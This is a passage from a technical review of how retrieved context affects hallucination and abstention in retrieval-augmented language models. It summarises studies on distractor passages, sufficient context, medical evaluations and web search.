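# How added context can make retrieval-augmented language models hallucinate

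## What is retrieval-augmented generation, and what counts as a hallucination in it?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches an outside store for material that seems relevant to a question and adds it to the prompt as context, and a language model then generates an answer from both the question and the context. Context usually helps, because a model can recall only part of its training data and has no newer information. But it can also cause errors. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. Meta's Llama-2-13B named the right actor when asked, without added context, who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*. It answered incorrectly when the prompt also included an irrelevant retrieved passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor who played a character called Cooper Barrett.

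Llama-2-13B is weak by present standards. Newer models' average accuracy looks much steadier, but added context can still change their individual answers. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of gibberish before benchmark questions. With reasoning switched off, the average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on each of four benchmarks. Some answers still flipped from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, and accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 4 to 12 points, depending on the benchmark. More reasoning reduced these flips but did not eliminate them. Readable text can do more damage than gibberish. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on a graduate economics exam, and one irrelevant passage cut the share of correct answers from 62.2% to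 49.1%.

### Why retrieval came in

The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). A language model stores facts in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and what it can recall from them without any context is its parametric knowledge. Lewis and colleagues saw three problems with relying on this knowledge alone: it is hard to revise or extend, it offers little insight into where an answer came from, and the model may hallucinate, meaning that it states something false as fact. People can, by contrast, read and edit an outside store of text.

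To demonstrate the editing, Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each one, using a copy of Wikipedia from one date or the other. With the copy that matched the date, it named the right leader about 70% of the time. With the 2016 copy, it named the 2018 leader only 4% of the time. Replacing the copy therefore updated the system's answers without retraining, but it also means that an outdated copy will produce outdated answers. Lewis and colleagues also warned that Wikipedia, or any other source, will probably never be entirely factual.

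In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021), Shuster, Poff and colleagues had expert annotators check 100 chatbot replies per system for factual errors. Without retrieval, 68.2% of the replies contained a hallucination; with it, between 7.9% and 21.5% did, depending on the design. The baseline model had 400 million parameters, which was very small even then, so it lacked a lot of knowledge that retrieval could supply. But when the best design received 25 documents instead of five, its hallucination rate rose from 7.9% to 19.8%.

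### From documents to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, a RAG system splits its documents into passages and indexes them. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. An encoder, which is a small neural network, turned each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts on similar topics get similar embeddings. The index stores the embeddings in a form that allows fast search.

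When a question arrives, another encoder turns it into an embedding too, and the retriever looks for the chunks that fit it best. In the design of Lewis and colleagues the probability of picking chunk $z$ for question $x$ is

$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\mathbf{d}(z)^{\top}\mathbf{q}(x)\right),$$

where $\mathbf{d}(z)$ and $\mathbf{q}(x)$ are the two embeddings. The system keeps the $k$ highest-scoring chunks, typically five or ten in those experiments. An older method, BM25, scores passages by the words they share with the question. Both methods measure a kind of resemblance. Neither checks whether a passage contains the answer, let alone whether what it states is true, and a passage about an actor named Jason resembles a question about who plays Jason quite well.

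This makes choosing $k$ a trade-off. On a fact-checking task, the top document that Lewis and colleagues retrieved came from a correct article in 71% of cases, and at least one of the top ten did in 90%. A larger $k$ therefore retrieves more gold passages (those that contain the correct answer), but also more distractors, which lack the answer and may lead the model to a wrong one.

Many systems then add a reranker, a second model that reorders the retrieved passages by judged relevance. Shuster and colleagues explain that the retriever compresses the question and passage separately and compares them only at the end, through a single product of their embeddings. Comparing them word by word ranks passages better but takes far too much computation for millions of documents, so the reranker does this only for the passages already retrieved.

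Next the system builds the prompt. In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) write it as $P = [I \parallel C \parallel Q]$: an instruction, the context and the question, joined end to end. In the older experiment they reproduced, the instruction told the model to extract a short answer from the documents, or to reply "NO-RES" if none contained the answer. The system's designer also chooses the order of the passages, so the gold passage may be next to the question or far from it.

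Finally the model generates. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, put the whole process in one line:

$$P(A \mid Q) = P_{\phi}(C \mid Q)\, P_{\theta}(A \mid Q, C).$$

The retriever $\phi$ supplies context $C$ for question $Q$, and the generator $\theta$ produces answer $A$ token by token, each token depending on the question, the context and the tokens before it. A wrong answer can start in either the retriever or the generator. The formula has no term for whether $C$ is true or relevant, so the generator has to discount bad context itself. The original design helped by running the generator on each passage separately and weighting the results by retrieval score, so that a doubtful match counted for less. A system that pastes $k$ passages into one prompt loses this weighting.

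The context may instead be a set of graph facts, usually written as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Canada, capital, Ottawa), or a list of entities that a program has linked to the question. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, also include the results of tool calls, snippets of earlier conversation and agent traces. Igbekele and Daramola (2026), in *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques*, review agentic systems in which models route queries, hand work to one another and evaluate the output, so retrieval may happen many times for one question. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) evaluates retrieval, the delivery of evidence and the completion of the answer separately. An agent may, for example, find the right source without the decisive passage reaching the prompt.

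### Two tests of an answer

Anyone judging a RAG answer can ask whether it is true, and can ask whether the context supports it. Igbekele and Daramola list these separately, as correctness and faithfulness, and they do come apart. All four combinations can arise from the question of what the capital of Germany is:

| | The context supports the answer | The context does not support the answer |
|---|---|---|
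| The answer is true | Context: "Germany's capital city is Berlin." Answer: Berlin | Context: "Computers are useful." Answer: Berlin |
| The answer is false | Context: "The capital of Germany is Munich." Answer: Munich | Context: "The capital of France is Paris." Answer: Paris |

Researchers use "hallucination" for both kinds of failure. In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) call an answer a factuality hallucination when it conflicts with real-world facts, as when a model credits Thomas Edison with the telephone. They call an output a faithfulness hallucination when it departs from what the user supplied, as when a summary puts the source of the Nile in mountain ranges although the retrieved text puts it in the Great Lakes region. It is clearer to use "hallucination" only for a false answer stated as fact when a correct answer or an abstention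 was possible, and to call an answer "unsupported" if the context does not back it, whether or not it is true. Unsupported answers are often useful. The system of Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

False answers that the context supports deserve more suspicion than they usually get, because checking them against the context won't reveal the error. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) used short texts that stated false versions of simple facts, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia. In a pilot with 24 facts, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B got 23 right without any text, but followed the text on all 72 items that contradicted the facts. In the main experiment, the prompt told the models to answer only from the text. A model that repeated the falsehood was therefore following instructions, but its answer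 was still false. Accurate text can also become outdated. One of Shuster and colleagues' chatbots called Thierry Henry the current manager of the football club Monaco, which was true when they collected their copy of Wikipedia but no longer true when they checked.

An accurate source can still support a false answer if it is about something else. *When Retrieval Hurts* (2026) studied a system that drafts reports on chest X-rays, with three existing reports placed in the prompt as context. Relevant reports doubled the score for clinical findings, from 0.201 to 0.402, while the hallucination rate rose from 0.32 to 0.80. In 91% of cases, the drafts shared findings with the retrieved reports, which may well have been right about their own patients. There were only 100 drafts per condition, but an increase this large is unlikely to be due to chance. A better average score therefore does not necessarily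 mean fewer hallucinations.

### Closed-book answers and abstention

To tell whether the context caused an error, we need to compare the model's answer with its closed-book answer, where it gets only the question and relies on parametric knowledge. Yoran and colleagues also ran the *General Hospital* question closed-book on Llama-2-13B. Without that test, nobody could tell whether the passage caused the error or the model would have failed anyway.

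Abstention means declining to answer. It is sensible when the model cannot recall the answer and the context is insufficient, meaning roughly that it does not permit a definite answer. With one instruction that Mazuryk and colleagues tried, the model can abstain by writing "Unsure about answer", and the standard prompt in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* lets the model state that it cannot determine the answer. Mazuryk and colleagues point out that inviting abstention may push a model to refuse even when the answer is in the passage.

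Common scoring rules do not separate hallucinations from other responses marked wrong. Mazuryk and colleagues, following the older study's method, count a response as correct if it contains one of the accepted answer strings. An abstention ("NO-RES") and a confident wrong answer ("Munich") therefore both score zero. If accuracy falls after context is added, the model may be hallucinating more, abstaining more, or only giving answers in an unexpected form, such as "Roosevelt" when the list has "President Roosevelt".

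### Five classes of context

Recent work sorts context by its relation to the question. Kukreja and colleagues, in *The Intrusion Pathway*, use five classes and illustrate each on the prompt "The capital of Germany is":

| Class | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | The correct answer | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." |
| Counterfactual | A false answer to the question asked | "The capital of Germany is Munich." |
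| Related | The same relation, but for another entity | "The capital of France is Paris." |
| Irrelevant | A coherent statement from an unrelated domain | "Computers are useful." |
| Random | An arbitrary word or string without meaning as a statement | "Calculator." |

Older studies often classified context as "relevant" or "irrelevant" according to whether it contained the information needed for the answer. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) shows that this distinction is too coarse. For the prompt "Greece is located on the continent of", four very different sentences all count as irrelevant under the older definition: that Messi is a football player, that Japan is in Asia, that Greece is in Asia, and Chomsky's nonsense sentence about colorless green ideas. The sentence about Greece states a wrong answer, the one about Japan supplies a continent that would be wrong for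 Greece but has the right form for an answer, and the other two mention no continent.

Some of this "irrelevant" material helps. Given "In Argentina, people speak the language of", the model Llama-3.1-8B ranked "love" and "football" among its most likely continuations. After a sentence stating that the primary language of Russia is Russian, the top candidates shifted to Spanish. The added sentence does not contain the answer, but it makes clear what kind of answer is expected. Grouping it with the Messi sentence would average a helpful effect with a harmful one.

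Papers do not yet use the five labels uniformly, so comparing their results requires looking at the examples behind the labels. Niu and colleagues' counterfactual sentences are false claims about some other entity, such as "Japan is in Africa" before the question about Greece, whereas *The Intrusion Pathway* reserves the term for false claims about the entity the question asks about. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) count "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" as related to the German capital, though the sentence does not concern capitals. Mazuryk and colleagues' "random" documents are ordinary Wikipedia passages chosen at random, most of which would fall under "irrelevant" in the table. Yoran and colleagues call the passage about Jason Gerhardt irrelevant, but it is related context in the five-class scheme because it links an actor to a role, as the question does,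 though both the actor and the role are different.

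## Does supplying outside knowledge reduce wrong answers or cause them?

Supplying outside knowledge does both, often in the same experiment. A model can answer a question correctly, answer it wrongly or abstain, and added context can change which of these it does. If the context turns many abstentions into right answers and a smaller number into wrong ones, both accuracy and the number of hallucinations rise. The same data may therefore lead someone who measures accuracy to conclude that retrieval helps and someone who counts wrong answers to conclude that it harms.

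The choice of questions also affects whether a study can detect any benefit from context. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) counts only questions that its two models already answered correctly closed-book. The share that the models then got wrong rose with the proportion of false material in the context. This method isolates harm well, but it can't show benefit because the closed-book answers were already right. Comparing the two requires a full set of questions, a separate count for each outcome, and a way to tell whether the context had enough information to answer each question.

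### Sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for whether a context contains enough information to answer a question. The context is sufficient if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in it. "Plausible" means that it could be an answer to the question, so a question about someone's birthplace needs a location. The context also has to settle any ambiguity. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

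Context can be highly relevant to a question and still insufficient to answer it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, a Google post about the same work (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), gives the example of a question asking which famous laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that names CERN is sufficient, but one that only explains that 404 errors come from mistyped addresses and deleted pages is not.

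The definition of sufficient context does not require $A'$ to be true, so "The capital of Germany is Munich" is sufficient context for a question about Germany's capital. Joren and colleagues deliberately left out that requirement because a system in use has no answer key to check against. A passage can therefore be sufficient context without being a gold passage.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro labeled thousands of cases automatically. It was prompted to list the smaller questions that needed settling, including hidden assumptions and any arithmetic, then answer them from the context and output 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient. The prompt includes one worked example, about the year in which the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. The context identifies the publisher as the British Railways Board and gives the board's years of operation as 1963 to 2001, so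 the label is 1.

The rater matched human labels on 93% of 115 cases without seeing the correct answers. Searching the context for the correct answer string matched them on 81%. The cases were deliberately hard, with plenty of related but insufficient material. Because the sample is small, the true accuracy could easily be a few points lower or higher.

Of the same 115 cases, 63 had sufficient context and 52 had insufficient context. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 2 wrong answers with sufficient context and 19 with insufficient context. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 9 and 21, and GPT-4o gave 8 and 8. Better retrieval would probably have prevented many of Claude's errors, but at most half of GPT-4o's. With insufficient context, every model abstained more often than it gave a wrong answer, though on larger datasets wrong answers were often more common than abstentions.

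Leading models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Some of these were yes-or-no questions, which a guess gets right half the time, and some the models could answer without the context. In other cases the context supplied a missing fact. For example, it listed the actresses in a film, and the model had learned in training which of them had played a part in a certain television series. A rule that made the model abstain whenever context was insufficient would prevent all of these correct answers.

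### What happens to abstention

The best-known result in *Sufficient Context* is that models decline to answer less often when they are given context. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o from 34.4% to 31.2%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may make a model more confident, but the percentages alone can't confirm this explanation. Retrieval is also meant to reduce abstentions, provided the new answers are correct.

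So it matters which questions these figures cover, but the passage that gives them doesn't name a dataset. A chart caption links Gemini's 100% to FreshQA, whose questions have answers that change over time, so a model without current information has good reason to decline. On FreshQA, 77.4% of the questions had sufficient context. Claude answered 73.1% of those correctly and 33.3% of the rest, or about 64% overall, so it can't also have abstained on 52% of all the questions. If all the figures come from FreshQA, the lower ones probably cover only the questions with insufficient context.

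That reading makes the result more troubling, because Gemini had declined every question without context. With insufficient context, it declined 18.6%, answered 41.2% correctly and, by subtraction, got about 40% wrong. Retrieving insufficient context would then have led to almost as many wrong answers as right ones.

Rashtchian and Juan report that Google's Gemma model gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. An increase is believable, but the sixfold figure probably overstates the effect of the context. The charts in *Sufficient Context* compare results without context for a whole dataset with retrieval results for only the questions where the context was insufficient. Those questions may well be harder than average, which could explain some of the difference. On the 52 hand-labelled cases with insufficient context, Gemma's error rate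 was 34.6%.

### A count per 1,000 questions

An earlier version of *Sufficient Context* had results for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that show the accounting clearly. The final version leaves them out, although Joren and colleagues still name Llama 3.1 in their conference abstract, so the figures are more useful as an illustration than as a measurement. The questions come from Musique, a dataset that joins two to four simple questions into a harder one and supplies 20 snippets of text with each. Scaled up from a sample of 500, the results per 1,000 questions are:

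| Llama 3.1 8B | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Right among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 28 | 764 | 208 | 12% |
| With retrieval | 196 | 536 | 268 | 42% |

With outside knowledge, the model gives seven times as many right answers, and 42% of its answers are right instead of 12%. But it also gives 60 more wrong answers across the 1,000 questions, because it attempts 228 more.

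Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a wrong answer costs. Let a right answer be worth 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-c$. Retrieval then changes the total score by

$$168 - 60c,$$

which is positive as long as $c$ is below 2.8. For a pub quiz, retrieval is plainly worthwhile. For drug doses, where one wrong answer may well outweigh three right ones, this model would do better without it (and better still if nobody used it for drug doses). Ordinary accuracy sets $c$ to zero.

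On the same dataset, added context instead reduced the wrong answers from Mistral's 7B model, from 636 to 594 per 1,000 questions. The difference makes sense given how often each model was wrong before retrieval. Mistral had 636 wrong answers that context could correct and only 364 right answers or abstentions that it could turn wrong, while Llama had 208 and 792. A model that rarely abstains has fewer responses that context can turn wrong. Even after retrieval, though, Mistral gave more than twice as many wrong answers as Llama.

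These are net changes, so they don't show how many answers changed in each direction. Some of Llama's 28 original right answers may have become wrong while a larger number of its other answers became right. Only a question-by-question comparison would show whether this happened.

### When context makes a model more cautious

Context doesn't always reduce abstention. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game *Minecraft*. They used a copy of the game's wiki from March 31, 2025, and wrote 300 questions about features the wiki documented only after that date. They also checked for signs that the models had learned about these features in training. The correct response was therefore to abstain.

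Retrieving five passages once made models abstain significantly more often in 38 of 40 configurations (each a model with step-by-step reasoning switched on or off). One question asked how much protection copper horse armor gives. Without retrieval, Llama 3.3 70B answered 8 points, but the correct answer is 4. With retrieval, it abstained. Google's Gemma 4 31B also abstained, explaining that the passages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. In this case, the related passages made it easier to see that the evidence was missing.

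This result is consistent with the fall in abstention that Joren and colleagues found. Their questions all had answers, so a model could properly abstain less once it had better information. The 300 *Minecraft* questions had no answer in either source, so any attempt to answer them was a failure. But the result rules out the general claim that the mere presence of context makes models overconfident.

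Repeated searching seems to undo the benefit. When Thakur and colleagues let models request up to two more rounds of retrieval if they judged the passages insufficient, correct abstention fell significantly in 30 of 40 configurations compared with a single retrieval. Accuracy on 700 answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Retrieving ten passages per search instead of five also lowered correct abstention.

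*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off when models could search up to ten times. Half of its 1,188 questions had no proper answer because they concerned the future, rested on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or were ambiguous (one asked for the capital of Georgia). Across nine models, search raised accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%, but with search the models correctly declined to answer 47.7% of the other half, down from 54.7%.

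Most of the drop in abstention comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models' average fell only from about 52.7% to 50.2% with search, and they gave many more right answers. But when Xie and colleagues raised the number of searches allowed to OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19, its accuracy peaked at around seven searches and then levelled off, while its abstention kept getting worse.

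The kind of context also matters. In a test in *I Don't Know* (2026), a GPT-based system answered 22 of 30 questions confidently when it had relevant context and 19 of 30 when the context was incomplete. With irrelevant context, it and three variants of it expressed uncertainty in 114 of 120 cases. The test was very small, but the pattern fits the larger studies. A model may stay cautious when the material is obviously irrelevant, but fill in the rest when the material covers only half the question. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) likewise reports that most models abstained appropriately when a passage was cut short, but often hallucinated when general knowledge seemed enough to complete the answer.

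Retrieved context can also lower accuracy by making a model too cautious to answer, even when it doesn't cause hallucination. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant, compared models that received a fixed set of five retrieved abstracts with the same models given only the question. All three scored lower with the abstracts. When the relevant document was missing from the set, a model tended to treat the information as unavailable, even where it could have answered from parametric knowledge. In one comparison, 162 of 199 queries ended with no final answer. The answers the models did give were slightly more reliable, and the drop in accuracy came mostly from unanswered questions.

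Some recent models rarely invent a missing fact. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, updated in August 2026, used 204 questions to test whether models would make up a figure that a long document did not contain. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 avoided this 98.1% of the time, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it worked as an agent, so its score isn't directly comparable. The test has no closed-book condition, so it can't show whether the documents made invention more or less likely. The results do show that recent models still differ a good deal, and that the high error rates of 2024 models with insufficient context can't be assumed for the best models of 2026.

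### Doctors check the answers

Most of these studies use a language model to mark the answers. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) instead used 18 medical experts, who made 80,502 judgments. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B each answered 200 questions twice, once without retrieved passages and once with 16. Half the questions came from real patients, and half were in the style of the United States medical licensing exam. The experts also judged the passages and the citations, so the study can show where the process went wrong.

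Retrieval was the first step to fail. Only 22% of the passages supported any of the points a correct answer needed, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages retrieved did. Together, the passages covered about a third of the necessary points. The sources were reputable (PubMed, clinical guidelines, medical textbooks), so the problem was mostly in finding the right passages. Retrieval was worse for the exam-style questions than for the patients' questions, probably because the exam questions' long case histories gave the retriever many details to match that had little to do with the answer.

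Next, the models chose badly among the passages they had. The experts measured precision, the share of a model's cited passages that were relevant, and recall, the share of relevant passages that it cited:

| | Precision | Recall | Relevant passages cited per question | Irrelevant passages cited per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% | 49% | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 28% | 1.2 | 1.6 |

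Both models cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones. Their precision was above the roughly 22% expected from choosing passages at random, but far too low for a doctor to rely on their citations.

The final answers got slightly worse. The share of GPT-4o's answers with no factual error fell by 6 percentage points, from 68% to 62%, and Llama's fell by 1 point from 39.5%. The share of individual statements that were correct fell by 1.6 points for GPT-4o and 1.9 points for Llama. GPT-4o's small drop in correct statements can lower the share of error-free answers by much more, because its answers contained about 20 statements on average and one false statement was enough to fail an answer.

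These effects are modest. With 200 questions, a 6-point drop means 12 answers, and the experts agreed only moderately on what counted as factual. The result supports the narrower conclusion that this common design, with its 16 passages, failed to deliver the improvement people expect, but it does not prove that retrieval makes medical answers less accurate in general.

Kim and colleagues found that retrieval helped with necessary points that a retrieved passage supported and the model cited. GPT-4o's coverage of these points rose from 68.2% without retrieval to 71.7% with it, and Llama's rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. For points that no passage supported, GPT-4o's coverage fell from 64.2% to 62.1%, and Llama's fell from 51.3% to 44.8%. The averages combine the gain from good passages with the loss from bad ones, which were much more common.

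The effect of retrieval also depended on what the model already knew. On MedQA, a set of exam questions, GPT-4o scored 92.2% without retrieval and did worse with every number of passages tried. On MedMCQA, Llama scored 52.8% without retrieval and improved with every number of passages, reaching 62% with 32. But a weak starting score doesn't guarantee a gain, because Llama also did worse with retrieval on MedQA, where it started at 67.2%.

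### Web search and real citations

Newer models that run their own searches have shown much larger gains. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, each followed by two more questions from another model. Except on programming questions, the tested models had to cite a source for every factual claim, and an automatic judge looked up the sources and read them in full where it could.

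In *HalluHard*, web search cut the average hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2%, and that of GPT-5.2 with reasoning from 53.8% to 38.2%. On medical guidelines, Claude's rate fell from 85.6% to 29.2%. These results seem to contradict those of the medical experts, but the two studies measured different things. The experts judged whether a statement was true, whereas *HalluHard* counts a claim as a hallucination if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it, even if the claim is true. Many of these hallucinations would be better called unsupported answers. A model without search has to cite from memory, which puts it at a severe disadvantage on such a test even when its facts are right.

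The benefit is nonetheless real for anyone who needs to check a model's work, and *HalluHard* shows where it stops. For the questions about research papers, the judge recorded bad references separately from content that the source didn't support:

| | Bad reference | Unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
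| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search nearly eliminated invented references. It did much less to ensure that the sources supported the claims, and more than half of GPT-5.2's claims were still unsupported. One model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but described the questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge. According to the paper, the answers should not change over time.

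Fan and colleagues attribute part of the gap to file formats. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results, so they could cite a paper without having read the relevant page. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopedias, which may explain why Claude's claims held up better. The judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of decisions about content, so the percentages are approximate, but judging errors are far too small to explain the gap between the two kinds of failure.

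Search didn't lower the hallucination rate in every subject. With search, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 33.5% to 35.6% on legal questions, and Claude's rose from 25.7% to 29.0% on programming. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance. Without search, Claude had already done better on programming than on any other subject, and GPT-5.2 had done almost as well on legal questions as on programming, so there were fewer errors for search to correct in both cases.

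## Which loosely related passages mislead a model most?

Passages that name a plausible wrong answer to the question mislead models most. Passages that only share its topic do much less harm, and unrelated passages usually do less still. Early work did not separate the first two groups. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) called any highly ranked passage without the answer "distracting". Its example is a passage about the color of Joséphine's horse when the question is about the color of her husband Napoleon's horse. A passage about the battles Napoleon's horse went through would also count as distracting, although it names no color that a model could give as an answer.

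### Scoring a single passage

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, replaced this yes-or-no label with a score. They give a model a question $q$ and one passage $p$ that does not answer it. The prompt tells the model to use only the passage, to ignore its own knowledge, and to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage lacks the answer. Abstention is therefore always the right response, and the distracting effect is the probability that the model does anything else:

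$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P_{\text{LLM}}(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p).$$

The score runs from 0, when the model is certain to abstain, to 1, when it is certain not to. It takes little compute because it requires only the probability of the first token of "NO-RESPONSE", not a written answer. As a result, a model inclined to decline in other words, such as "The passage does not mention this", counts as distracted.

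Most passages score near the top or bottom of the scale. For Llama-3.1-8B, 72% were either weak distractors, which Amiraz and colleagues define as scoring below 0.2, or hard ones, which score above 0.8. The scores also correlated strongly across seven models from three families, so a passage that misleads one model will probably mislead others.

The score may pick up parametric knowledge. A model that remembers the answer may give it despite the instruction, and the passage then gets a high score although it had no influence. Amiraz and colleagues reply that they use the score to rank passages for the same question, and that answering from memory would affect all of those passages similarly. This defends the rankings, but not the fixed cutoffs of 0.2 and 0.8, which are the same for all questions. One of the seven models, Falcon-3-3B, often failed to abstain whatever the passage was, so its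 high scores are weak evidence about the passages.

A second experiment answers the objection better. Amiraz and colleagues put each distractor in a prompt beside the gold passage and measured accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. They tried both orders of the two passages and averaged the results. Four of the seven models scored as follows:

| | Gold passage alone | With a weak distractor | With a hard distractor |
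|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 80.4% | 73.7% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 81.5% | 73.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 80.1% | 75.2% |

Across all seven, a weak distractor lowered scores by 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points and a hard one by 5.9 to 11.5. If high scores came only from remembered answers, the hard passages would have lowered them no more than the weak ones did. Scores fell even though the correct answer was in the prompt every time.

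### A shared topic or a candidate answer

To find out what makes a passage distracting, Amiraz and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four kinds:

| Kind | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related topic | Material close to the question, without the answer | For a question about Abraham Lincoln's date of birth: his son Robert was born on August 1, 1843 |
| Hypothetical | A situation in which the answer would be different | For a question about fifth-anniversary gifts: couples in ancient Rome went on a week-long hunting trip |
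| Negation | A wrong answer, together with a denial | It is a misconception that students pay no tax on earnings |
| Modal | A wrong answer, marked as uncertain | Builders may have raised the pyramids with an encircling earth bank |

Of the four kinds, related-topic passages were the least distracting on average, and modal passages were the most. All but the related-topic passages offer a candidate answer to the question. A related-topic passage may contain a date or a name, but it belongs to someone or something else. Models seem fairly good at distinguishing Robert Lincoln's birthday from the one the question asks for, but they are worse at rejecting a wrong answer about the right subject, even when the passage includes a warning about it.

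One test question asks which movie has the song "On the Road Again". The gold passage connects the song with *Honeysuckle Rose*. The hard distractor, a modal passage, describes a popular but mistaken belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. With both passages in the prompt, Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The model answered correctly when a weak distractor replaced the hard one. The weak distractor listed other Willie Nelson songs and the films that used them, *The Soldier* and *Brokeback Mountain*. The distractor misled the model only when it connected a film to "On the Road Again" itself.

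The four kinds of passage overlap. For a question about who started "Roses are red, violets are blue", the negation passage says that it wasn't Shakespeare, Byron or Chaucer, but also claims that such verses began with the French poet Pierre de Ronsard. Llama-3.1-8B answered Ronsard, so its mistake was to repeat the passage's claim, not to ignore a negation. The kinds also differ in wording and subject matter. The comparison therefore supports the candidate-answer explanation but doesn't isolate it. Isolating it would require pairs of passages that differ only in whether a wrong answer appears.

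A candidate answer can also come from a passage in which everything is true. One question asks when the anime series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network, which was in April 2005. The retriever found a Wikipedia passage about the version dubbed by Funimation, which reached the channel on September 29, 2007. The passage had the maximum score of 1 for all seven models, and Llama-3.2-3B answered with the 2007 date even though the gold passage was also in the prompt. The passage matches the series and channel in the question, but its date is for a later version. In another case, Qwen-2.5-7B dated the first airbag in a car to 1987 because a passage described that year's Porsche 944 Turbo as the first car with driver and passenger airbags as standard equipment.

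### Why better retrieval returns worse distractors

Amiraz and colleagues found that real retrieved passages were among the most distracting they tested, and more distracting than most of those written to distract. For each question, they used a reranker to reorder the top 20 passages, then took the highest-ranked one that didn't contain the answer. For about 52% of the questions, no other method produced a more distracting passage.

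Among passages without the answer, the highest-ranked had the greatest distracting effect, and the effect fell steadily with rank. Adding a reranker further raised the average effect in the top five positions. This happens because a passage without the answer can reach the top only if it looks as though it has the answer. A reranker removes many passages with a superficial resemblance, and those that remain tend to have the right subject and the right kind of fact, like the passage about *One Piece*. The language model then responds to the same features.

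Cuconasu and colleagues had seen signs of this earlier. They replaced their usual retriever, Contriever, with ADORE, which was trained to tell relevant passages from similar-looking irrelevant ones. Llama-2-7B answered 56.4% of questions correctly with the gold passage alone. Accuracy fell to 42.8%, 39.7% and 38.0% when they added one, two or four distracting passages from Contriever, and to 40.7%, 38.2% and 36.3% when the passages came from ADORE.

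A better retriever is still worth using, because these comparisons cover only retrieval failures, and a better retriever has fewer of them. In a more realistic test by Cuconasu and colleagues, without a guaranteed gold passage, BM25 found a passage with the answer among its top four for 52% of questions and Contriever for 48%. Answers were 3 to 4 points more accurate with BM25. But a high relevance score does not mean a passage is safe, since the highest-scoring distractors are the most likely to cause a wrong answer.

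Moving away from the topic does make passages safer. Amiraz and colleagues built a retriever that subtracts the answer's embedding from the question's before searching:

$$E(q, a) = E_Q(q) - \lambda E_D(a).$$

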